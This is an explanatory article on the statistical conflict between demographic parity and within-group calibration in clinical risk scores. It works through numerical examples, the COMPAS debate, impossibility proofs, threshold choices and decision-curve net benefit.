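# Demographic Parity and Calibration in Clinical Risk Prediction

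## Risk scores, patient groups and the two criteria

Demographic parity and calibration are two criteria for judging whether a clinical risk model is fair to different groups of patients, mostly defined by race, ethnicity, sex or social position. A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the probability of a health outcome. Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of patients in every group for treatment, testing or extra care. Calibration holds when the estimated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs in each group, so one in five patients with an estimated risk of 20% has the outcome, whichever group they belong to. A model generally cannot meet both criteria when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, though each seems like something a hospital should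 want.

### From health records to a treatment decision

A common risk score estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. A doctor deciding whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, enters some of the patient's measurements into a calculator and gets back a percentage. In the United States, the recommended calculator now uses the PREVENT equations. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* added them to the cholesterol guidance in March 2026, when it replaced the 2018 version.

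To make such a score, developers first choose a recorded outcome, the event or quantity in the data that the model will learn to predict. Here it is a heart attack or stroke, fatal or not, as Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. The developers then need records of many people whose later health is known. For PREVENT, these covered 3.2 million adults between 1992 and 2022, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. Statistical fitting determines how much weight each input should carry. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists the inputs, which include age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and current medication, but not race. Women and men have separate equations. The model's output is the risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that doctors usually read as a percentage.

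A patient's recorded outcome may differ from their actual health. If a heart attack is never recorded, for example, the model treats the patient as not having had one. If recorded and actual outcomes differ more in one group than in another (label bias), a score can fit the records well and still misstate that group's risk.

A risk score affects care only when it is tied to an action, usually through a threshold at or above which a patient is flagged. Khan and Eaton set out several thresholds for the heart score. Below 3%, doctors mostly advise on diet and exercise. From 3% they may consider a statin after discussing it with the patient, from 5% they should start one, and from 10% they should use a high-intensity dose. These are defaults, and a doctor can still revise the risk estimate based on family history or a scan of the coronary arteries.

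Lowering a threshold catches more of the people who will have the outcome but also flags more who will not. Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021), in *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, contrast tests for strep throat and HIV. A clinic may accept false positives for strep throat to avoid missing any case, because the disease is common and the antibiotics are routine. A false positive for HIV can cause stigma and distress, so a clinic may prefer to avoid false positives even if it misses some infections. Decision analysts use a measure called net benefit to put missed cases and false positives on one scale.

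The number of people a score flags therefore depends on both the equation and the threshold. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, separated the two effects using national survey data on 24,199 adults. Replacing the older equations with PREVENT at the old threshold of 7.5% would have removed 10.4 million Americans from the group who receive a statin or qualify for one. Lowering the threshold to 5% would have put about 7.4 million back, for a net loss of 3.0 million. The share of people in this group fell by 4.0 percentage points among men but rose by 0.6 points among women, and it fell by 4.3 points among Black adults and 1.5 points among White adults. These figures include people who already take a statin or qualify because of diabetes or another illness, as well as those who qualify because their risk score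 crosses the threshold.

### Two groups of a thousand patients

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and every patient's true risk is either 5% or 30%. The model predicts every patient's risk correctly, and doctors treat anyone whose risk is 10% or higher.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% risk | 800 | 400 |
| Patients at 30% risk | 200 | 600 |
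| Expected outcomes | 40 + 60 = 100 | 20 + 180 = 200 |
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Patients flagged at a 10% threshold | 200 | 600 |
| Flag rate | 20% | 60% |

The base rate is the share of patients in a group who have the outcome. The flag rate, or positive-prediction rate, is the share whose risk scores are at or above the threshold. In the formulas, Y is 1 for a patient who has the outcome and 0 for one who does not, S is the risk score, G is the group and t is the threshold. The vertical bar means "among patients with".

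Base rate of group g: P(Y = 1 | G = g)

Flag rate of group g: P(S ≥ t | G = g)

Group B has twice as many expected outcomes as group A but three times as many flagged patients. Whether a patient is flagged depends only on whether their score is above the threshold, not how far above, so the gap in flag rates can be much wider or narrower than the gap in base rates.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, means equal flag rates across groups:

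P(S ≥ t | G = A) = P(S ≥ t | G = B)

The example fails this at a threshold of 10%, where 20% of one group and 60% of the other are flagged. At a threshold of 3% it would pass, since every patient in both groups would be flagged. Parity at one threshold is a fairly weak property because a change of guideline can create or remove it without any change to the model. Full-distribution parity is stricter. It requires the equation above to hold for every value of t, which means the scores must have the same distribution in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, mention a version that compares only the average score of each group. In the example, those averages are 10% and 20%.

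Many people who like the idea of parity would not apply it to whole groups without adjustment, because one group may be older or have more of some other illness. Conditional demographic parity means equal flag rates among patients who are alike in stated legitimate factors, here written L:

P(S ≥ t | L = l, G = A) = P(S ≥ t | L = l, G = B)

Whether the example meets the conditional criterion then depends on which factors L includes. Suppose that all the patients at 30% risk have kidney disease and none of the others do. If kidney disease counts as a legitimate factor, the example meets the criterion, because doctors flag all the patients with kidney disease in both groups and nobody else. If it does not count, the gap between 20% and 60% remains.

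### Calibration and sufficiency

Calibration within groups means that, among patients of any one group who have a risk score of r, a share r have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

The example meets this by construction. Among patients with a score of 30%, 60 of the 200 in group A and 180 of the 600 in group B have the outcome, which is 30% in each group.

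Hardly any data set has enough patients at each exact score to check the formula directly, so analysts use coarser tests. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* describes two of them. The first divides a group's mean predicted risk by its observed event rate, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions are correct on average. But the ratio can be 1 even if predicted risk is too high for healthy patients and too low for sick ones, because the errors can cancel. The second test therefore splits patients into tenths by predicted risk and compares prediction with outcome in each tenth.

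Sufficiency is a slightly looser condition. Patients with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group, but that chance may differ from the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = B), for every score r

If the model doubled every score, patients at 5% risk would get 10% and patients at 30% would get 60%. The scores would still satisfy sufficiency, because a score of 60% would correspond to the same 30% risk in both groups. But they would no longer be calibrated, and a doctor who kept to the 10% threshold would now treat all 2,000 patients. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that calibration within groups always implies sufficiency, and that scores satisfying sufficiency can be calibrated by using the same conversion for every group. In this example, the conversion is to halve every score. They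 take the term "sufficiency" from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, whose textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* was formally published in 2023.

Many studies also mention equalised odds, a criterion that requires true-positive and false-positive rates each to be equal across groups. In symbols, P(S ≥ t | Y = y, G = A) = P(S ≥ t | Y = y, G = B), both for patients with the outcome (y = 1) and for those without it (y = 0).

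### What draws people to each

Demographic parity is most clearly attractive when a flag brings help that almost any patient would welcome. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, describe a hospital that tries to shorten stays by predicting which inpatients could go home soonest and assigning them case managers. If patients from poorer, mostly African American neighbourhoods tend to stay longer, the hospital's model will direct case managers towards richer, mostly white patients. Even if the predictions were entirely accurate, the hospital would be giving extra help to the people who probably need it least. The case comes from University of Chicago Medicine, where data scientists and the equity committee found the problem.

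A hospital can also check parity without outcome data. It can count its flagged patients today, but it must wait ten years to check a prediction of ten-year heart risk. And the outcome data may be poor. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine a model that decides which patients with chest pain should set off an emergency call to the cardiac catheterisation team, who thread a tube into the heart's arteries. If doctors in the past sent too few African American women for the procedure, a model trained on their decisions will under-identify these women and still look correct against the records. Requiring equal flag rates would counteract this. Mitchell and colleagues give a broader reason for parity. Someone may accept that the recorded difference between groups is real but believe that injustice produced it and that decisions should not perpetuate that injustice.

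Calibration appeals for a plainer reason. A predicted risk of 30% should mean a 30% risk in every patient group, or doctors will be misled about some of their patients. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Framingham Offspring Risk Score for type 2 diabetes, which was more likely to underestimate risk in Black people and overestimate it in White people. Errors in either direction can do harm. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018) points out that patients whose risk is underestimated may have heart attacks that treatment would have prevented, while those whose risk is overestimated may suffer side effects from drugs they did not need.

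Kleinberg and colleagues argue that when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, a decision-maker who knows this has an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently according to their group, and that calibration removes this incentive. Ordinary good modelling also tends to produce calibration without any special effort at fairness, provided the data are plentiful, representative and well measured. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that PREVENT was well calibrated across racial and ethnic groups in more than 361,000 patients. But any such check compares scores with recorded outcomes, so flaws in the records also affect the result.

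### From criminal courts to clinics

Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, as Mitchell and colleagues note. But the present debate was shaped by a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime.

In May of that year ProPublica's *Machine Bias* called the software biased, based on the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Reporters had used two years of records to see who faced new charges. Among defendants who did not re-offend, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did re-offend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, against 28.0% of Black defendants.

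Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that its scores predicted equally well for both races. ProPublica agreed on the underlying fact, that about 60% of the people rated higher risk went on to commit new crimes whether they were Black or white, but still objected to how the errors fell. In September Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the data and found similar rates of re-arrest for white and Black defendants in each band: 29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium, 73% and 75% at high. The base rates were far apart, at 39% for white defendants and 52% for Black defendants. (COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so strictly this is evidence of rough sufficiency, though most of the literature calls it calibration.)

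Both sides had calculated correctly, and the invented patients above show the same pattern. Among patients who never have the outcome, doctors flag 140 of 900 (16%) in group A and 420 of 800 (53%) in group B, yet every flagged patient has the same 30% risk. Later in 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such conflicts are unavoidable outside special cases. They named medical testing as another field where the problem would arise, particularly for conditions whose frequency varies widely between groups.

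Demographic parity played only a small part in the COMPAS debate, which was about equal error rates versus equal predictive value. It became more prominent in medicine, where the first papers appeared close together in 2018. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* tested whether models trained on electronic health records could meet equalised odds when predicting heart risk, and found that they could, but did worse in other respects. In November, Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues (2018) introduced the subject to readers of a leading medical journal in *Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data*. In December, Rajkomar and colleagues described the COMPAS debate to physicians and listed demographic parity, which they called "equal allocation", with equal accuracy and equal patient outcomes as goals a hospital might choose.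 They warned that the criteria conflict and that choosing one for a given use requires clinical and ethical reasoning.

In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) argued for distinguishing algorithmic fairness from algorithmic bias in discussions of health care, but the terminology has remained inconsistent. Chakradeo and colleagues advise clinicians to focus less on the names of the metrics than on which quantities a study compares between groups. Their glossary for clinicians includes calibration and equalised odds but not demographic parity.

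## The proof that the two criteria conflict, and its exceptions

When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, no risk score can be calibrated within both groups and also have the same distribution in both. The proof is short and applies to any score, whether it comes from a regression, a neural network or a doctor's guess. But it does not rule out equal flag rates at a single threshold, which is the kind of parity a hospital following one guideline would probably check.

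### The proof

In group A of the running example, 100 of the 1,000 patients have the outcome, so the base rate is 10%. The group's scores also add up to 100 (800 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.30), so the mean score equals the base rate.

The same is true of any calibrated score. Summing over every possible score r:

Mean score of group g = Σ r × P(S = r | G = g)

= Σ P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = g) × P(S = r | G = g)

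= P(Y = 1 | G = g), the base rate of group g

In the middle line, calibration lets us replace r with a probability of the outcome. The last line adds up the outcomes across all scores.

Full-distribution parity gives both groups the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same mean score. Calibration makes each group's mean score equal to its base rate. A score can therefore meet both criteria only if the base rates are equal. In the running example they are 10% and 20%, so no score can meet both.

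The argument assumes only that the two groups have equal mean scores, so calibration also conflicts with the weaker version of parity, which compares only averages. Kleinberg and colleagues state the result in this form in a short comment after the proof of their better-known theorem. That theorem concerns calibration and two "balance" conditions. The first requires patients who have the outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and the second requires the same for patients who do not have it. The running example fails both conditions. Among patients with the outcome, the average score is 20% in group A and 27.5% in group B. Among those without it, the averages are about 9% and 18%.

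Their proof also starts from the fact that a calibrated group's total score equals its number of outcomes. Let x be the average score of patients without the outcome and y the average score of patients with it, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then:

Group A: 900x + 100y = 100

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be equivalent, and many other values would also satisfy them. The theorem therefore has two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction.

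Even perfect predictions violate demographic parity when the groups' outcome rates differ. A score of 1 for everyone who will have the outcome and 0 for everyone else flags 10% of group A and 20% of group B at every threshold above zero. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) gives a lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates under parity. In the simplest case, a yes/no prediction flags the same share f of each group. It must be wrong for at least |f − 10%| of group A and |f − 20%| of group B, which add up to at least 10 percentage points for any f.

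### Scores that are not probabilities

Parity also conflicts with sufficiency, a condition looser than calibration that requires only that a given score go with the same chance of the outcome in both groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove this in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook. A developer therefore cannot avoid the conflict by using scores that are not literal probabilities, such as those from COMPAS.

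Write c(r) for the chance of the outcome at score r. Under sufficiency it is the same function for both groups, so:

Base rate of group g = Σ c(r) × P(S = r | G = g)

Under full-distribution parity, the weights P(S = r | G = g) are also the same for both groups. The right-hand side is then identical for A and B, so their base rates are equal. The proof doesn't use the numerical values of r, so it also works for scores that are letters or colours. Barocas and colleagues derive the result from a general rule about conditional independence, so their version also covers outcomes with more than two values, such as the stages of a disease.

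In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) compare this result with the conflicts that involve equalised odds across all thresholds. When base rates differ, a score can satisfy both equalised odds and parity if it carries no information about the outcome, and both equalised odds and sufficiency if it predicts perfectly. Neither is much use to a clinic, but both are possible. No score can satisfy both parity and sufficiency when base rates differ. Giving every patient the same score, for example, achieves parity but violates sufficiency, because that score corresponds to a 10% risk in group A and a 20% risk in group B.

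### How close a score can come

Real models are never exactly calibrated, so it matters how much miscalibration parity would require. Define a group's average calibration error as the average distance between a patient's score and the actual outcome rate among members of the group with that score. A group's mean score can differ from its base rate by no more than this, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the mean. Going from A's base rate to A's mean score, then to B's mean score, then to B's base rate gives:

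Gap in base rates ≤ gap in mean scores + calibration error in A + calibration error in B

If the base rates are 10% in group A and 20% in group B, and the groups have equal mean scores, their calibration errors must total at least 10 percentage points. The developer has some choice about how to divide this error between the groups. Giving everyone a score of 15% produces 5 points of error in each group, while giving everyone 10% produces all 10 points in group B. A partial move towards parity requires less error. For example, if the mean scores are 13% in group A and 17% in group B, the minimum total is 6 points.

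Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021), in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, found the same one-for-one trade-off when an opponent picks the outcomes to make forecasting as hard as possible. The forecaster issues probabilities one at a time, seeing each person's features but not their group. If the opponent also sees only the features, the smallest calibration error (summed over the groups) that the forecaster can guarantee and the permitted gap in mean forecasts add up to the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions, apart from rounding. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the groups share no feature values. If the opponent can see the group as well, the total is always 1. The inequality above explains both totals, since each is the largest gap in base rates that the opponent can create.

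The proof applies only when calibration is required within each group. Chzhen and colleagues show that calibration across the whole population is compatible with parity. In the running example, 300 of the 2,000 patients have the outcome, so a score of 15% for everyone satisfies parity and is calibrated overall, but it is wrong in both groups. A developer who reports only overall calibration has therefore not shown that the scores are calibrated within any group.

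### Parity at one threshold

Most clinical decisions depend on one or a few thresholds, and the two criteria can both hold at those thresholds. The table changes the running example so that both groups have the same number of higher-risk patients, but the risk those patients face differs between the groups. Each score still exactly matches the patients' actual risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
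| Lower-risk patients | 800 at 5% | 800 at 10% |
| Higher-risk patients | 200 at 30% | 200 at 60% |
| Expected outcomes | 40 + 60 = 100 | 80 + 120 = 200 |
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Flag rate at an 8% threshold | 20% | 100% |
| Flag rate at a 20% threshold | 20% | 20% |
| Flag rate at a 40% threshold | 0% | 20% |

At a threshold of 20%, doctors flag a fifth of each group. Calibration and demographic parity both hold, even though the base rates differ as much as before. The difference between predicted risks of 30% and 60% doesn't affect the flag rate, because both are above the threshold.

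The two groups' flag rates are equal at the clinic's threshold but differ at others, and the difference averaged over all thresholds equals the gap in base rates. A patient with a score of 30% is flagged at 30% of all possible thresholds between 0 and 1, so a group's mean score equals its flag rate averaged over all thresholds. For a calibrated score, the mean is also the group's base rate. In the table, flag rates differ by 80 points for thresholds between 5% and 10%, a twentieth of the full range, which contributes 4 points to the average. They differ by 20 points for thresholds between 30% and 60%, which contributes 6. The total is the 10-point gap in base rates.

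Small gaps in base rates can still produce large gaps in flag rates, especially for rare outcomes. Suppose the base rates are 4% and 5% and nobody's risk is above 10%. With calibrated scores, the gap in flag rates averages one point across all thresholds from 0% to 100%. Nobody is flagged at thresholds above 10%, so the gap must average 10 points across the thresholds below that.

A hospital that checks a few thresholds cannot conclude that parity holds at the rest. Smola and Smola prove that no finite number of thresholds is enough if the score can take infinitely many values. This matters most when the threshold moves with the supply of beds or staff. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) consider this kind of triage in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*. They examine a rule related to parity, that each group's share of the flagged patients should match its share of the patients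 who have the outcome. The example in the table breaks this rule at 20%, where group B has two-thirds of the outcomes but only half of the flags. The paper shows that following such a rule over a range of thresholds generally conflicts with predicting risk accurately, because the distribution of true risk can differ in shape between groups.

Equal base rates make it possible for a score to meet both criteria, but an informative, calibrated score may still fail parity. Suppose everyone in one group has a risk of 10%, while half of another group has a risk of 5% and half has 15%. Both base rates are 10%, but a threshold of 12% flags nobody in the first group and half of the second. A similar gap can arise when a model predicts better in one group than in another. Petersen and colleagues trained a model to predict diagnoses of major depression from demographic information, using national registry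 data on more than 400,000 people. The model's chance of ranking a random patient with a diagnosis above a random patient without one ranged from 60% to 75% across groups. Groups with better predictions tended to get more extreme scores, so more of their members passed a high threshold.

People have also overstated the conflict between calibration and equalised odds. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) explains how calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. Petersen and colleagues note that the impossibility holds only when both criteria are applied to the scores or both to the decisions.

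### When doctors see only a yes or no

The single-threshold exception disappears if doctors see an alert instead of a score and the alert has to mean the same thing in both groups. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as sufficiency applied to the decision. Flagged patients must have the same chance of the outcome in both groups, and so must unflagged patients. For each group:

Base rate = flag rate × risk among the flagged + (1 − flag rate) × risk among the unflagged

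If the flag rate, the risk among patients with an alert, and the risk among those without one are all equal across groups, the base rates are equal too. In the table, patients with an alert at 20% have a 30% risk in group A and a 60% risk in group B, while those without an alert have risks of 5% and 10%. A doctor who sees the scores knows about this difference, but one who sees only the alert would treat patients with very different risks alike.

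A model can equalise one of the two answers without the other. Suppose group B had 200 patients at 30% and 800 at 17.5%, with group A as before. A threshold of 20% would again flag a fifth of each group, and an alert would now mean a 30% risk for everyone. The groups would differ only in their unflagged patients, 40 of whom would have the outcome in group A and 140 in group B. Someone who compared only the flag rates and the accuracy of the alerts would miss this difference.

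### Two ways to force parity

When a calibrated score fails parity at the threshold in use, one remedy is to set a different threshold for each group. Suppose the hospital in the original running example wants to flag 40% of each group, for a total of 800 patients, the same number as before. In group A, it would flag all 200 patients at 30% and a random quarter of the 800 at 5%. In group B, it would flag a random two-thirds of the 600 at 30%. The random choices are necessary only because so many patients have identical scores. With finely graded scores, a lower threshold for A and a higher one for B would achieve the same rates.

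The scores have not changed and are still calibrated. The conflict now appears in the treatment decisions, where some patients in group A get treatment at a risk of 5% while some in group B go without at 30%. The flag also no longer means the same thing in both groups, since flagged patients have an average risk of 17.5% in group A and 30% in group B.

Barocas and colleagues point out that a hospital or bank can adjust thresholds without retraining the model or knowing how it works. The usual objection is that setting thresholds by group openly treats people differently. However, Mitchell and colleagues report that the most useful rule that satisfies parity generally has to use a person's group, both to estimate risk and to set the threshold. A method that uses group membership in training but not in the final prediction can at best match that rule.

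Barocas and colleagues tried group-specific thresholds on real credit scores, using 2003 data on about 174,000 Americans. They assumed that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good loan earns, and chose thresholds to maximise profit while accepting the same share of each racial group. Error rates still differed widely between groups. Among people who later fell seriously behind on payments, this rule would have accepted Black applicants more than three times as often as Asian applicants.

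The other remedy, quantile matching, changes the scores. It ranks patients within their own group and gives patients of equal rank the same new score, such as the average of the two groups' original scores at that rank.

| Rank within group | Original score in A | Original score in B | New score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Next 40% | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Highest 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

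Ties again have to be split at random, so half of group A's 5% patients have their scores raised to 17.5%, and two-thirds of group B's 30% patients have theirs lowered to 17.5%. Both groups now have the same distribution of scores and the same flag rate at every threshold. But patients who score 17.5% have an actual risk of 5% in group A and 30% in group B. The average calibration error is 5 points in each group, and the total of 10 is the smallest that the inequality allows for any way of equalising the scores.

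An ordinary calibration check might not reveal this, because the new scores are perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole. Across both groups, 800 patients have a score of 17.5%, and 140 of them, exactly 17.5%, have the outcome. Petersen and colleagues argue that scores adjusted this way for fair representation are no longer a risk model, though a hospital could still use them to rank patients. They suggest that developers might report the estimated risk and the suggested ranking separately. This seems sensible, since it lets a doctor tell a patient their actual risk whatever rule decides who gets the treatment.

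Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, add a third route for clinical models, in which a penalty during training worsens the model's fit. A poorer fit alone does not exempt a model from the proof, so if its scores have the same distribution in both groups, they are miscalibrated in at least one.

### Why ordinary training favours calibration

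Developers who do nothing about fairness tend to end up with calibrated scores and unequal flag rates. This follows from how training works. A typical method picks the model with the smallest average loss, such as the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. For a patient with true risk p and score s, the expected squared loss is:

p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The model cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects chance, but it can reduce (s − p)² by moving s towards p. Quantile matching gave 400 patients in group A a score of 17.5% when their risk was 5%, which added 0.125², or about 0.016, to each patient's expected loss. A training method that could identify those patients would lower their scores and undo the matching.

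Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, bound the calibration error using the excess risk, which is the difference between the loss of the model's score s and that of the ideal score p, the true risk given the patient's features and group. For squared loss, the excess risk is the average of (s − p)². An average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance, so the calibration error is at most the square root of the excess risk. After quantile matching, the excess risk is 0.00625, which gives a bound of about 7.9 percentage points. The actual average error is 5 points. The general theorem also covers sufficiency and other common losses, and allows errors of up to about four times the square root of the excess risk.

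Good training reduces the excess risk and so the calibration error. The gap in mean scores must then approach the gap in base rates, by the inequality above. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind, so a better model is, if anything, more likely to violate parity than a poor one. Pfohl and colleagues therefore expect clinical models trained in the ordinary way to be calibrated within groups and to violate parity when outcome incidence or the distribution of risk differs between groups.

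Liu and colleagues tested the theory by using census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A standard logistic regression was close to calibrated for both sexes and across racial groups. Removing the group variable from the inputs made it only slightly less calibrated. With more training data, the violation of sufficiency by race shrank towards zero, while the violation of equalised odds did not. The data are not medical, but the theory is not specific to income.

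Because calibration is this easy to achieve, it is weak evidence that a model is good or fair. Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B have the outcome. Giving everyone their group's rate as a score is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 15% then flags all of B and none of A. Barocas and colleagues add that requiring sufficiency would not change current practice much. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard of fairness only where one would expect ordinary machine learning, given enough data, to be fair.

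The tendency also holds only if the model is flexible enough, has enough data, and has inputs that roughly reveal which group a patient belongs to. The single-threshold example shows what happens without such inputs. Suppose the higher-risk patients in both groups are those with a positive blood test, and the test result is the model's only input. Positive patients have the outcome 180 times in 400 and negative patients 120 times in 1,600, so training produces scores of 45% and 7.5%. A fifth of each group gets the higher score, so the scores satisfy full-distribution parity. But the true risk after a positive test is 30% in one group and 60% in the other, and no amount of extra data will correct the score unless the model gets an input that separates the groups.

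Small groups are a further difficulty. Liu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a group's calibration error shrinks only with the square root of the number of its members in the training data. Cutting that error to a tenth would take a hundred times as many patients from the group, however many the data include from other groups.

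## What a treatment decision needs from a predicted risk

Whether to treat a patient depends on the treatment's possible benefit and harm, and on how likely the patient is to have the outcome without it. Decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty, uses the benefit and harm to set a threshold, the risk above which treatment is worthwhile. Under certain conditions, applying the same threshold to well-calibrated, informative scores gives the best decisions in every group, and requiring that the same share of patients be flagged in each group can leave every group worse off. These conditions often don't hold in practice, and a well-calibrated score is not necessarily informative.

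### Where a threshold comes from

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) explains how to calculate thresholds for testing and treating patients. In the simplest case, no further test is available and the doctor must either treat or not. Either choice can be made for a patient who would have had the outcome without treatment or for one who would not, so there are four possible results. Each result has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is.

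Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, and its side effects are on average a fortieth as bad as a heart attack. If a heart attack has a utility of −1, the four utilities are:

| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a heart attack without the drug | −0.75 − 0.025 = −0.775 | −1 |
| Would not have one | −0.025 | 0 |

Treating someone in the first row gains 0.225, which we can call B for benefit. Treating someone in the second row loses 0.025, or H for harm. For a patient whose risk is p, treatment is worthwhile when the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss:

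p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the threshold:

t = H / (B + H) = 0.025 / 0.25 = 10%

The treatment threshold t in the running example is 10%. As odds, it is t / (1 − t) = H / B = 1/9, where H is the harm of treating someone who would not have had a heart attack and B is the benefit of treating someone who would. Failing to treat someone who would have had a heart attack is therefore nine times as bad as treating someone who would not.

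Doctors can also work out their risk threshold from the number of procedures they would accept to find one case. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a urologist who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That urologist has a threshold of 10%, and therefore considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

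For a preventive drug, B + H is the relative risk reduction, the fraction of events that the drug prevents. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives the threshold as the treatment's harm divided by its relative risk reduction. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues express the harm as the largest number of patients one would be willing to treat to prevent one event. If that number is 40 and the drug prevents a quarter of events, the threshold is 1 / (40 × 0.25), again 10%.

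The base rate does not appear in any of these formulas. A patient at 12% risk should get the drug whether their group's average risk is 5% or 25%. Pfohl and colleagues point out that the best threshold is therefore the same for all groups with calibrated predictions and the same utilities. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the same kind of threshold for bail and lending decisions and argue that treating people of similar risk similarly is often fairer than equalising statistics across groups.

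Guideline thresholds are not always calculated from explicit weights for benefits and harms. *The meaning of thresholds* (Foryciarz, 2021) explains how an American committee chose the older 7.5% threshold for statins in 2013. The committee considered 5% and 7.5%, which matched event rates in the untreated arms of relevant trials. At 7.5%, treatment would prevent more heart attacks and strokes than it would cause cases of diabetes. But the committee did not quantify how much worse a heart attack is than diabetes. Counting them as equally bad would have given a threshold of about 2.5% for moderate doses and 6% for high doses, and giving heart attacks more weight would have lowered both. The 7.5% threshold was therefore an expert judgement, and a calculation of who gains or loses from it depends on that judgement.

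### What a miscalibrated score does

If a model's scores are twice the true risk, a doctor who treats patients scoring 10% or higher will give the drug to some whose true risk is only 5%, and it does those patients more harm than good. If the model doubles the risk only in group B, the doctor starts treating group A at a true risk of 10% and group B at 5%, while believing that the same threshold applies to both.

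*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) uses this equivalence in a moral argument that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a fair procedure. If a threshold is appropriate, using miscalibrated scores amounts to using an inappropriate threshold, which exposes some people to unjustified differences in treatment.

Adjusting the score threshold can correct the error without changing the model. If scores in group B are double the true risk, a threshold of 20% on B's scores restores the intended 10% risk threshold. Pfohl and colleagues give the general rule of finding the score at which the observed risk equals the intended threshold. Using different score thresholds for different groups can therefore treat patients with equal risks equally, whereas setting thresholds to equalise flag rates generally treats them differently.

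*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a large error of this kind. Researchers tested two scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. The scores were almost equally good at ranking patients, but one of them, NICE Framingham, overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated score, QRISK2.

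### Net benefit

To compare ways of using a score, we need to count both the patients it helps and the patients it harms. Vickers and Elkin proposed a method for this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), starting from the idea that a person's threshold reveals how they weigh the two kinds of error. Net benefit is:

Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

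The weight t / (1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, which equals H / B. At a threshold of 10%, nine false positives cancel out one true positive, while at 50% it takes only one. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 true cases per 100 patients with no false positives.

In group A of the running example, doctors who use a 10% treatment threshold treat 200 patients, 60 of whom would have the outcome. The net benefit is (60 − 140/9) / 1,000, or 0.044. In group B they treat 600 patients, 180 of whom would have the outcome, and the net benefit is (180 − 420/9) / 1,000, or 0.133.

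Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the formula in a way that makes it easier to see what drives these numbers:

Net benefit = flag rate / (1 − t) × (outcome rate among the flagged − t)

Flagged patients have a 30% risk in both groups, 20 percentage points above the threshold. Group B's net benefit is three times as large only because doctors flag three times as many people in that group.

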